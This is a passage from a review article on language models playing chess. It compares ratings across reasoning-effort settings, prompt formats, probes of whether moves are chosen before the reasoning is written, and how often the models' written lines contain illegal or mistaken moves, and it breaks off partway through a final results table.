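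Comparing the blunder rates requires some caution because the model faced different positions at each setting. A model that plays better gets further ahead, and the Lichess formula gives little weight to errors by a player who is far ahead. Losing a rook when 15 pawns up lowers the winning chance only from 99.6% to 97.5%, which is too small a drop to count even as an inaccuracy. Some of the fall in the blunder rate from 11.2% to 4.2% could come from the model being far ahead more often in medium-effort games.

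### Timeouts

At high effort, OpenAI's models sometimes failed to answer within the ten-minute limit. Against Dragon, o4-mini timed out in 6 of 33 games at skill 1 and in 8 of 30 at skill 2. With a one-hour limit, 4 of 6 games still timed out. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that certain prompts cause the model to fail.

Games that timed out were excluded from the results against the random player and, according to the paper, counted as losses against Dragon. But the paper lists 27 games for o4-mini at high effort, which is exactly the 33 attempted minus the 6 timeouts, so the timeouts appear to have been excluded there too. Counting those 6 as losses lowers the score from 61.1% to 50.0%, slightly below the 53.8% o4-mini achieved at medium effort. Excluding them could bias the score, however, because the model may time out most often in positions it finds hard. Whether high effort improved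 o4-mini's play against Dragon therefore depends on whether timeouts count as losses.

### Newer models at several settings

ChessBench LLM, an independent rating table, covers newer models at different effort levels. Models play one another and a set of engines with fixed ratings, and the site scales the results to approximate Lichess Classical ratings. Each prompt contains the position in FEN, a diagram, the moves so far and any reasoning the model produced earlier in the game. A model that plays an illegal move gets one retry, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The ratings below are from mid-November 2026.

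| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 188 | 516 | 681 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1864 | 1996 | – |

Each figure is based on 14 to 82 games and has a 95% interval of 100 to 250 points either way, so small differences mean little. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,200 points between low and medium effort, and Gemini 3 Pro gained more than 1,300 between medium and high. GPT-5.5 gained about 400 points from a little reasoning and nothing measurable from more. GPT-5.6 Sol's results at its top three settings are also too close to tell apart. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b improved more gradually.

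Gemini 3 Flash improved partly because it made fewer illegal moves. Its first attempt at a move was legal 92.4% of the time at minimal effort and 97.9% at medium, and a second failure ends the game. But GPT-5.5 at low effort had a similar rate, 98.0%, and was rated more than 1,300 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash at medium. Gemini 3 Flash must therefore also have chosen much better legal moves.

The models can read their earlier reasoning, so a high-effort player may also benefit from plans it wrote several moves ago. In LLM CHESS, where every move starts fresh, any benefit has to come from text written for the current move.

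### How the position reaches the model

Changes to the prompt can improve play as much as more reasoning does. Kolasani and colleagues tested several prompts with o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, in 30 games each against the random player.

| Version | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board always in the prompt | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3% | 68.3% |
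| Both in the prompt, moving is the only action | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board as plain letters | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Board in FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 76.7% | 75.0% |

The standard version draws the board with Unicode chess symbols. Replacing the drawing with FEN raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 95.0%. The model scored about as high with the standard board at high effort, but it wrote eight times as many tokens. For Grok 3 Mini, the change of notation made almost no difference. Removing the list of legal moves had a much larger effect, lowering its score from 63.3% to 36.7%.

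If clearer notation can replace most of the extra effort, o4-mini may have spent much of that effort working out where the pieces stood. Running o4-mini at every effort level with both board formats would test this. If more effort helped less once the model had FEN, reading the board would explain much of the original gain. The test would need a stronger opponent than the random player, because o4-mini's score with FEN is already near the maximum.

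Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6%, below its rate at medium effort without them, but raised its score by only about three points. A list of moves resembles the game records common in training text, so it may help the model recognise familiar patterns, though Kolasani and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, avoid the problem of unequal positions by testing GPT-5 on the same 1,500 positions at minimal and at moderate effort. They wanted to know whether reasoning still helps when a model can't rely on what it has seen in training. A third of the positions are familiar ones that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third come from ten random moves by each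 side from the starting position and don't appear in the database. For the rest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, producing positions that would almost never occur in a real game.

GPT-5 received each position in FEN, without a list of legal moves, and had to return one move and a short justification. Pleiss and colleagues measured how many centipawns each move lost compared with Stockfish's evaluation, capped the loss at 1,000, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. The table shows the average losses, some of which are calculated from the percentages and overall mean that they report.

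| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Scattered pieces | 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 |

Reasoning helped in all three groups, which strengthens the result from LLM CHESS because the positions were identical. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 played strange positions badly, losing the equivalent of about three pawns per move on average.

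Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the benefit per token. They divide the percentage reduction by the number of tokens and get 22.5% per thousand tokens in familiar positions, 7.2% after random moves and 3.8% with scattered pieces. They conclude from this that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation and is not an independent way of working things out.

The ranking depends on measuring the gain as a percentage. A thousand tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in familiar positions, 36 after random moves and 32 with scattered pieces, so by that measure familiar positions improved least. Pleiss and colleagues prefer percentages because the three groups start from such different levels, which is a fair reason. But a player losing 51 centipawns has little room to improve, and the choice of measure reverses the conclusion about where reasoning helps most. Both measures are averages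 over the whole trace, so they don't show what another thousand tokens would have added.

Much of the gain in the scattered positions came from proposing fewer illegal moves. At minimal effort, GPT-5 proposed an illegal move in at least 70% of them, which accounts for at least 700 centipawns of the average loss of 846. At moderate effort the average loss was 299, so at most 30% of its moves can have been illegal. A model can avoid illegal moves by reading the board correctly and applying the rules, without considering the opponent's replies. In the familiar positions, the average loss at minimal effort was only 51, so illegal moves must have been rare. The improvement to 12 is therefore better evidence that reasoning helped GPT-5 choose between legal moves, although it might have done so by recalling opening theory.

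GPT-5 also wrote five times as much about scattered positions as about familiar ones, and it played far worse in the scattered ones. Longer reasoning would therefore correlate with worse play in a comparison that didn't control for the position. Traces are longer partly because the positions are harder, so the comparison has to hold the position fixed and vary the effort.

### What the extra text could be doing

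These models play better with more reasoning effort, which is hard to reconcile with the view that their written reasoning only justifies moves they have already chosen, though that could still be true in easy positions.

The other three accounts remain possible. To separate them, researchers could sort positions by how many plies it takes to see why the tempting move fails. In the example position, Rxe5 looks good until the fourth ply. If extra effort helped most in positions like that one, that would favour search. If it helped just as much where the first reply refutes the tempting move, comparing candidate moves would be enough to explain the benefit. Neither Kolasani and colleagues nor Pleiss and colleagues break their results down this way.

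Raising the effort setting can also change several parts of a model's reasoning at once. The model may examine more candidate moves, follow each one further, or check the board again before answering, all of which add tokens. Without the closed models' reasoning traces, outsiders can't tell which of these accounts for the better moves.

To add breadth without adding depth, Kolasani and colleagues ran three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort and gave their answers to o4-mini at medium effort, which chose the final move against Dragon at skill 1. With three copies, this setup scored slightly better than o4-mini at medium effort alone, but with five it scored slightly worse than with three. This is weak evidence against the comparison account, on which more candidates should help, because copies of the same model often propose the same move. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's reasoning, so the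 final model presumably received the proposed moves without the analysis behind them. The small gain shows that polling the same model several times is a poor substitute for having it write more, but the experiment did not test whether considering more candidates within one trace helps.

### Playing strength since August 2025

The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated against Dragon in 2025 was o3 at low effort, at about 758 Elo on the chess.com scale, where the average player was rated 611. Allowing for the disadvantage of playing Black, a player rated 758 should score about 94% against Dragon at skill 1 and 46% at skill 5. o3 scored 82% and 72%. It did worse than expected against weak opposition and better than expected against stronger opposition, until skill 10, where it scored 3%. A single rating therefore describes o3's play poorly, and testing it against only the weakest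 opponents would also have been misleading.

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, launched the Kaggle Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other. It opened with a knockout event for eight models, including o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Chessdom reported that o3 won. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match lasted at most four games, too few to show which model was stronger. The organisers based their ranking on a separate set of more than 40 matches per pairing. In those matches, the models played from text alone, without tools or any check on whether their moves were legal.

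By 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings in the Arena, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly attributes their play to pattern recognition and "intuition", which narrow the search as they do for human players, and cites remarks in the models' thoughts about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. These remarks don't establish what determined the moves. Intuition alone also doesn't explain well why Gemini 3 Flash needed medium effort to play well and was rated about 1,500 points lower at minimal effort.

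Gemini models also led other chess rankings during 2026. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the reasoning table of another chess leaderboard on 26 April, with 1869 points among 265 entries. In ChessBench LLM's mid-November ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort was first with 2243, but it had played only 13 games and its interval ran from 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort had 2178 after 18 games, GPT-6 Astra at high effort had 1996 after 61, and o3 had 1334. For comparison, the table fixes Maia-1900, an engine trained to imitate human club players, at 1816. The site estimates that the leader's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the international chess federation's (FIDE) scale.

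These figures are on different scales from o3's 758. For example, the random player has a fixed rating of 400 on ChessBench LLM but a calculated rating of −122 in the study by Kolasani and colleagues. The public leaderboard for that study's project, LLM Chess, now combines games against the random player and Dragon into one rating, and leaves the rating blank for a model that wins or loses every game.

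Reasoning effort doesn't explain the whole ranking on ChessBench LLM either. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, is rated 1643 there without any written reasoning, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's rating at every effort level.

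## How well language models play when they write nothing before the move

A trace can be a justification for a move the model has already chosen only if the model can find a reasonable move without writing. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can do this, and it outplays many reasoning models. It is less clear whether reasoning models can do it.

### Continuing a game record

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives instead of taking turns in a conversation. OpenAI designed it to write English, but Carlini describes how people online soon discovered that it played chess roughly as well as a skilled human. To get a move, a user gives it an unfinished game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a format with a few header lines and a numbered list of moves, and the model writes what comes next.

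Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, measured its strength in 439 games against Stockfish 16, weakened to skill levels with estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. In his prompts, he used headers for a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, though headers for an ordinary tournament worked just as well. He limited each answer to five or six tokens, enough for a move and nothing else.

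The model scored 38% in the 369 games in which it made no illegal move, which gives a rating of 1743. Counting the other 70 games as losses lowers the rating to 1696. In 49 of those 70, the illegal move was the text 1-0, the notation for a win by White. The model was nearly always playing Black when it wrote this, so it was in effect resigning. Stockfish found White mating or far ahead in 44 of the 48 such games that Acher analysed.

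Random sampling made a bigger difference. Acher ran most games at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, and the rating over those games was 1742. At temperature 0.8, where the software sometimes takes a less probable token, the rating fell to 1519. His overall estimate was 1750, give or take 50.

Acher also began 73 games with ten random moves, to take the model out of openings it might have memorised. The model made an illegal move in only two of them. The random moves usually left one side far ahead, so these games can't be used to rate the model, but they suggest it could keep track of positions it had never seen.

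### Why chat models did worse

GPT-4, a newer model, scored 4.5 points in 94 games against Stockfish and made an illegal move in 30 of them. Acher estimated its rating at about 1300 and thought its training for chat probably caused the weak play.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest level. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which held its own. Dynomight proposed four explanations for this: that large models can play chess until instruction training destroys the ability, that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more chess games, that its architecture differed in some useful way, or that chess competes with other kinds of training data. A commenter in *Rauno's Shortform*, a discussion thread, objected that Dynomight had given models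 without instruction training an instruction instead of a text to continue, which might explain their poor play.

Dynomight's next experiments also suggested that the prompt's format affects how well a model plays. Willison (2024) summarises them in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reporting that two changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game and a valid reply. The other was to have the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own, which recreates the kind of record that a completion model continues. This second change meant that GPT-4o wrote something before its move, but it wrote only past moves, so written look-ahead can't explain the improvement.

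*fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports a similar effect in gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. After fine-tuning, it played much better when the prompt gave the game as one block of moves than when it split the moves into alternating messages. Acher sent GPT-4 every move as a separate message, so his estimate of 1300 may well be too low. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included PGN games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. A chat model that plays badly without reasoning may therefore be able to play better with a different prompt.

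### Networks trained on an engine's verdicts

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play well without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes a position in FEN and one legal move as input and predicts which of 128 equal bands between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, it does this for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.

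This method chooses moves myopically, with a very good static evaluation. In the example position, Stockfish finds the mate after Rxe5, so it would label the capture as losing. A network that predicted this label correctly would play h3 without producing a line of moves.

Against humans on Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 66.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A solution counted only if every move matched. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. It was still weaker than its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, which was rated 2711 to the network's 2299 in a tournament between the programs.

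Search also makes a strong network play much better. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines search with a neural network. Part of that network, the policy network, can propose a move in a single pass. In the same tournament, the policy network alone was rated 2292, and the engine with 400 search simulations per move was rated 2858. By the Elo formula, the searching version should score about 96% against the policy network.

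Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, got strong play from an ordinary pretrained language model, a version of Llama that they describe as having 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on positions from the dataset released by Ruoss and colleagues. Each prompt gave the position in FEN, listed the legal moves and asked for the best one. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 0.6% to 58%. Junkin and Nathanson estimated the model's rating at 2630 from 1,000 games against each of eleven Stockfish levels. They trained it only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary.

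### Look-ahead without text

A model that writes no lines may still calculate them internally. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network on puzzles that a weaker network failed, and found that Leela's choice of move often depended on information stored at the square where the same player's next move would land. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, could predict that later move with 92% accuracy. They call this look-ahead rather than search because they showed that the network represents one future line, but not that it compares several.

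If a language model does the same, it could choose h3 because of the mate on e1 and then write a trace that leaves the mate out. The trace would be a poor account of the choice, but the model would still have chosen the move by looking ahead.

### Why the ratings don't form a ranking

The same network can have very different ratings depending on its opponents.

| Player | Rating | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
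| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | about 1750 | weakened Stockfish (Acher) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | bots on Lichess |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2895 | humans on Lichess |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | bots on Lichess |
| Leela's policy network | 2224 | bots on Lichess |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 2630 | weakened Stockfish (Junkin and Nathanson) |

The transformer has two ratings from the same site, 2895 and 2299. If two players on one scale were 596 points apart, the stronger would be expected to score 97%. The Llama model's rating of 2630 falls between the transformer's two, so these ratings don't show which model is stronger.

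Ratings against weakened Stockfish also have problems. Acher warns that the published estimates for its skill levels apply to only one version, and that some of its settings are very sensitive to hardware and workload. To calculate the figure of 1696, Acher counted a single illegal move as a loss, while Junkin and Nathanson ended a game only after more than five in a row. This allowance almost never applied, since 99.91% of their model's moves on test positions were legal. Junkin and Nathanson also caution that their ratings are not equivalent to FIDE ratings for humans.

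For the same reason, o3's rating of 758 on the chess.com scale can't be compared directly with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating. ChessBench LLM rates both models, and the gap there is about 300 points rather than a thousand.

### What reasoning models can do without a trace

Language models can play strong chess in a single pass, without written search, but the strongest players in the table are specialists. Saplin, one of the researchers behind LLM CHESS, notes that language models fine-tuned for chess can't be good chat models. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model almost never found Stockfish's move, so general training had given it little of this skill. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained a model to name the best move immediately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. It is more plausible that a model has a good move available before it writes its reasoning if it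 was trained this way than if it had only general training.

For general reasoning models, the best evidence comes from reducing their reasoning effort. At their lowest settings, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 rank below the random player on ChessBench LLM, although forfeits for illegal moves may hide some good moves. GPT-5 at minimal effort lost little per move in the familiar positions that Pleiss and colleagues used, so it often found a decent move with little or no reasoning.

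Their results also put a lower limit on how often reasoning changed GPT-5's move. In positions with scattered pieces, the share of illegal moves fell from at least 70% at minimal effort to at most 30% at moderate effort. GPT-5 therefore switched from an illegal move to a legal one in at least 40% of those positions, so its reasoning there did more than justify a move it had already chosen. The familiar positions give no such limit, because a small fall in the average loss could come from a few changed moves or from many.

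These comparisons are limited because a model with its reasoning turned down may not choose the move it would have chosen at the start of a normal trace. The experiments with GPT-4o also suggest that a different prompt could reveal more single-pass skill. A fairer test would give a reasoning model a PGN record to continue, with its thinking switched off.

### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

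Probes offer a more direct test. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes/no questions. The researchers record the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token before the reasoning and average them separately for questions the model ends up answering with yes and with no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

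They measure how closely $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\mathbf{w}$ on new questions. If this score separates the questions the model later answers yes from those it later answers no, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similar probe to predict whether reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function. The probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the answer, and in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the decision direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the written reasoning often supported the new decision instead of opposing it, as expected under the justification account. The equivalent test in chess would be to push a model's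 activations towards Rxe5 and see whether writing out Rd1+ still led it to reject the capture.

Other tasks give different results. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a logit lens could read the answer, Canberra, at the question mark of the prompt, well before Gemma-3-4B wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a task with no surface cues to the answer, because every candidate appears once, in the same role and in a random place. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, about chance (18.0%). In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may act or abstain, probes at four points in the reasoning showed that the decision formed late.

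One explanation is that the answer is available early when the prompt makes it easy to find, and later when the model has to work it out. In chess, a recapture may be like the Canberra question, while the trap in the example position may be more like the task with symmetrical candidates. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't test chess.

A chess probe would also need a strict control, because it might detect that h3 is a good move without detecting that the model has chosen it. Similarly, Stockfish can often predict a strong player's move from the position alone, because both find the best move. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* addresses a different ambiguity by testing whether a probe reads the final answer or just the candidate that the model is about to name.

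Running the model many times on the same position would avoid part of this problem. The network's activations before the first token are essentially the same on every run, so if 30 traces end in h3 and 20 in Rxe5, the difference must come from the text written along the way or from the random draw of the final move. If all 50 end in h3, the move may have been fixed before the first token, or the model may have found the mate every time. Researchers could distinguish these cases by looking for positions in which the model takes the knight when it answers at once but plays h3 after nearly every trace.

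## Whether the written lines are true of the board

If a model's move depends on the lines it writes, errors in those lines can lead it to a bad move. Minimax backup works only if every move in a line is legal, the replies are ones a good opponent would choose, and the score at the end is right. In the example position, Kh2 would be an illegal reply to Rd1+, h6 would be an implausible reply to Rxe5, and it would be wrong to call the position level after Rxe5 Rd1+ Re1.

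Published examples of these errors come from both explanations and traces. Dionisopoulos and colleagues print a trace with impossible moves. In it, Llama 4 Maverick, an ordinary language model, reasons before choosing a move for Black. The model dismisses the pawn move g7g6 as too passive, but g7 is empty and a black pawn is already on g6. It also puts the king on e7 and a rook on f8, although the board it copied out a few lines earlier has a pawn on e7 and a bishop on f8. It then plays b8c6, which is legal.

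*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, includes an example with an implausible reply. In the position `8/pn2Q3/1p1p2pk/2pP2rp/P1P2q2/1NP5/6B1/2R4K`, Black plays Qh4+, and White has only two legal replies, Kg1 and Bh3. One commentary is right that Black is winning, but its lines don't show why. It calls Bh3 natural, although that move allows Qxh3 mate. Against Kg1 it proposes Qh2+, but the white king can take the queen. It omits Rxg2+, which gives up the rook to open the diagonal between the two queens and wins White's queen.

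A model's final judgment of a line can be false. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a model to generate an explanation of a candidate move as training data. The prompt included the engine's line and the position at the end of it, but the model wrongly claimed that the line left Black a pawn down.

### How errors add up

Let $p_i$ be the probability that ply $i$ is right, given that all the earlier plies are. The probability that a line of $n$ plies is right throughout is

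$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

If each ply independently has probability $p$ of being right, a line of $n$ plies is wholly right with probability $p^n$. A six-ply line is wholly right 74% of the time at 0.95 per ply, and 53% of the time at 0.90. A line is more likely to be wrong than right once it reaches fourteen plies at 0.95, or seven at 0.90. Comparing several candidates adds more plies that could be wrong. Three candidates with a four-ply line each involve twelve plies, and at 0.95 all twelve are right only 54% of the time.

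The probability of getting a ply right varies. Re1 is White's only legal answer to Rd1+, so a model that can apply the rules should find it easily. Later plies may be harder, because the model has to work out where the pieces stand after moves that never appear on a board. Errors also cluster, since a model that wrongly places the king on e7 will go wrong in every line that involves the king, while its other lines may be fine. As a result, more lines are entirely right than you would expect from the average accuracy per ply. If a model gets every ply right in half of all positions and 80% of plies right in the rest, its average is 90%, but 63% of its six-ply lines are entirely right, compared with 53% if every ply had a 90% chance of being right.

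These error rates also suggest how much weight a player should give to unreliable lines. Suppose each ply is right with probability $p$, and once a ply is wrong, the static score is the best remaining guess. The expected value of a position then follows the discount rule from the comparison account, with $\gamma=p$. If $p=0.9$, the mate after Rxe5 still counts as about −146 after three backups, so White should avoid the capture. Lines this accurate justify only mild discounting, with weights far above the near-zero ones that Chen and colleagues fitted in four-in-a-row.

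Written lines also deserve less trust when a model chooses among many of them. Suppose White considers ten candidates, none of which wins, and each written line has an independent 5% chance of ending in an imaginary win. In about 40% of such positions, at least one candidate will look winning, and minimax backup will choose it. Writing more lines of this quality would make the problem worse. A static score is cruder, but it doesn't depend on future moves that may be impossible.

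### Illegal moves inside traces

Dionisopoulos and colleagues measured how often the moves named in a trace are legal. They used 400 positions in which the model had to find a move without being given a list of legal moves. Llama 4 Maverick extracted the player's moves from each trace, and a chess program checked them.

| Model | Moves named in the trace that are legal | Final moves that are legal |
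|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 70% | 94% |
| Their best 7-billion-parameter model | 90% | 98% |

The last model's figure for named moves was 47% before reinforcement learning.

The 70% for gpt-oss-120b may be too low. The program checked every move against the current position, so it could count a legal future move as illegal. In "a2a4 followed by a4a5", for instance, the second move isn't possible until the first has been played. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found few such cases when they reviewed traces. However, gpt-oss-120b answered 99.5% of simple questions about the board correctly and scored 0.96 out of 1 when listing the legal moves of a given piece. A model this accurate about the current board seems unlikely to name an impossible move there three times in ten. Some of the apparent errors may come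 from deeper in its lines, where they could be real errors or legal moves that the program checked against the wrong position.

To check whether the written lines match the board, researchers would have to replay each line and count the errors at each ply. Dionisopoulos and colleagues don't break their results down by depth, and they give no trace figures for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. Research on this question is thin. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of studies on human and machine chess and found much more work on assessing positions and choosing moves than on explicit planning or explanation.

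The legality of final moves is a poor substitute for checking the written lines, as the gap between 94% and 70% suggests. Many tests also supply the legal moves. In the experiments by Kolasani and colleagues, a model could ask for a list of them, and when Liu and colleagues put one in the prompt, illegal final moves almost disappeared. The list covers only the first ply, so the model still has to work out the opponent's replies. Liu and colleagues also found that models without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-V3, often skipped their analysis when they had the list and often chose better moves without the list.

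### Keeping track of the board

To write a legal line, a model has to update the position after every ply. Researchers mostly test this with the moves of real games. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on converting game records of 5 to 50 moves, taken from 10,000 Lichess games, into FEN. A score based on the legality of the next move averaged about 0.6 after five moves and fell sharply as the games got longer. Random boards scored less than 0.001. *ChessQA* (2025) describes similar failures over long move sequences in PGN2FEN, another such benchmark. GPT-4o is an old model without reasoning training, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

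A newer benchmark, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), uses ten million games and scores the exact board throughout a sequence instead of only at the end. This can show where a network starts to get the board wrong, but the benchmark compares network architectures rather than the traces of reasoning models.

Recent systems can follow much longer sequences. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) includes a game that the Fugu system won against an unnamed model. Both received the first 11 plies as a list of moves and played on without seeing a board or a list of legal moves. Fugu gave checkmate 55 plies later. This is one of four games the developer chose to print, so it doesn't show how often such play succeeds.

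The game also shows that a legal move can be a blunder. On move 19, White put its queen on a3, where a black bishop could capture it without loss. White had tracked the board well enough to find a legal move but missed or ignored the obvious reply.

Following a game is also easier in one respect than analysing a position, because the model never has to go back to an earlier position. In a trace, after finishing the line that begins with Rxe5, it has to put the knight back on e5 and the rook back on e1 before it considers h3. Tests with game records don't measure whether it can do this.

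### Errors in finished commentary

Hebbar and colleagues made more detailed counts of false claims in the text that models show to readers. They gave six models 325 positions in FEN, each with a move to explain. GPT-5.4 then split each commentary into small claims and checked them with chess tools, including Stockfish. When the models wrote without such tools, 10.8% of the checkable claims were false for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.0% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With thinking switched off, the rate was 44.1% for Qwen3-32B and 55.5% for Qwen3-8B.

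The type of error also varied by model. The open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided mistakes about the current board, but their lines became inconsistent after several moves. This is the closest evidence on how errors change with depth, although it concerns finished commentary, and Hebbar and colleagues don't give an error rate for each ply. Access to tools removed most of the simple errors. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as claiming that a sequence was forced when the opponent had a defence.

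The rates of false statements are probably underestimates, because human players agreed with the judge on 83–94% of the statements it marked false but on only 14–57% of those it marked correct.

Without tools, the models were also bad at judging whether the move was good. Of 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only about 5 of those were bad. A random pick of 39 would have included about 6 bad moves. With tools, it identified all 41, which shows that it could report an engine's verdict but not that its own judgment had improved.

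### Queen

A language model might write more accurate lines if it could draw on a chess network. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built such a model, called Queen, with about 4 billion parameters. It joins a Leela Chess Zero network of 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model with little or no chess training. Leela's network reads the position and computes an internal state for each of the 64 squares. It doesn't search or write anything. SmolLM3 writes the explanation, and 16 added layers let it read Leela's states as it does so:

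$$d \leftarrow d+\tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(d,e)$$

Here $d$ is the state inside the language model, $e$ is the state at a corresponding layer of Leela's network, and $\alpha$ is a learned number. Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, the connection has no effect at first, and training gradually strengthens it. Leela's states describe only the position on the board, so the language model has to work out later positions as it writes.

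Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection on questions about the current position and positions up to eight moves later. On new questions, the model was right 99.97% of the time about where pieces stood, both in the current position and after the given moves. Its accuracy on legal moves, captures, checks and attacks was 98.97% in the current position and 96.07% in later ones. A small language model with access to Leela's states can therefore track the board almost perfectly over short sequences of moves.

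The researchers next trained the model on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort. In each of seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, a second language model merged the three analyses into one explanation, and the model trained on the result. Before merging, a program cut each line just before its first illegal move or serious error, because the later moves depended on it. Over the seven rounds, the model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822, all at high reasoning effort. Each rating comes from only 32 games.

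To see how much Leela's network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They kept the training questions and tested the model just after it had learned from Sol's explanations. Its rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating they give a model that lost all 32 of its games. In tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that avoided a serious error fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. When they kept the network but skipped the training questions, the share was 1.3%. The model therefore depended on Leela's network for nearly all its skill, but it also had to learn to read it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the finished Queen or report how often the altered versions wrote sound lines.

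In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen's move differed 53.8% of the time from the one Leela's network would choose, and 14.7% of the time it was outside Leela's top five. Queen therefore doesn't simply copy Leela's network. But small influences can decide between almost equally good moves, so the disagreement doesn't show that Queen's written analysis determined its choice.

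### How often whole lines are sound

Bhaskar and colleagues asked each model for a best move and the principal variation that follows from it. They checked the moves with Stockfish, searching a million positions each time. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the expected winning rate by at least 10 points, the threshold at which Kolasani and colleagues call a move only an inaccuracy. Half of the 2,000 test positions were tactical puzzles, and the other half came from ordinary human games. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the first move, or the whole line, was free of mistakes.

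| Model | Puzzles, first move | Puzzles, whole line | Ordinary positions, first move | Ordinary positions, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6 | 68.8 | 97.1 | 66.6 |
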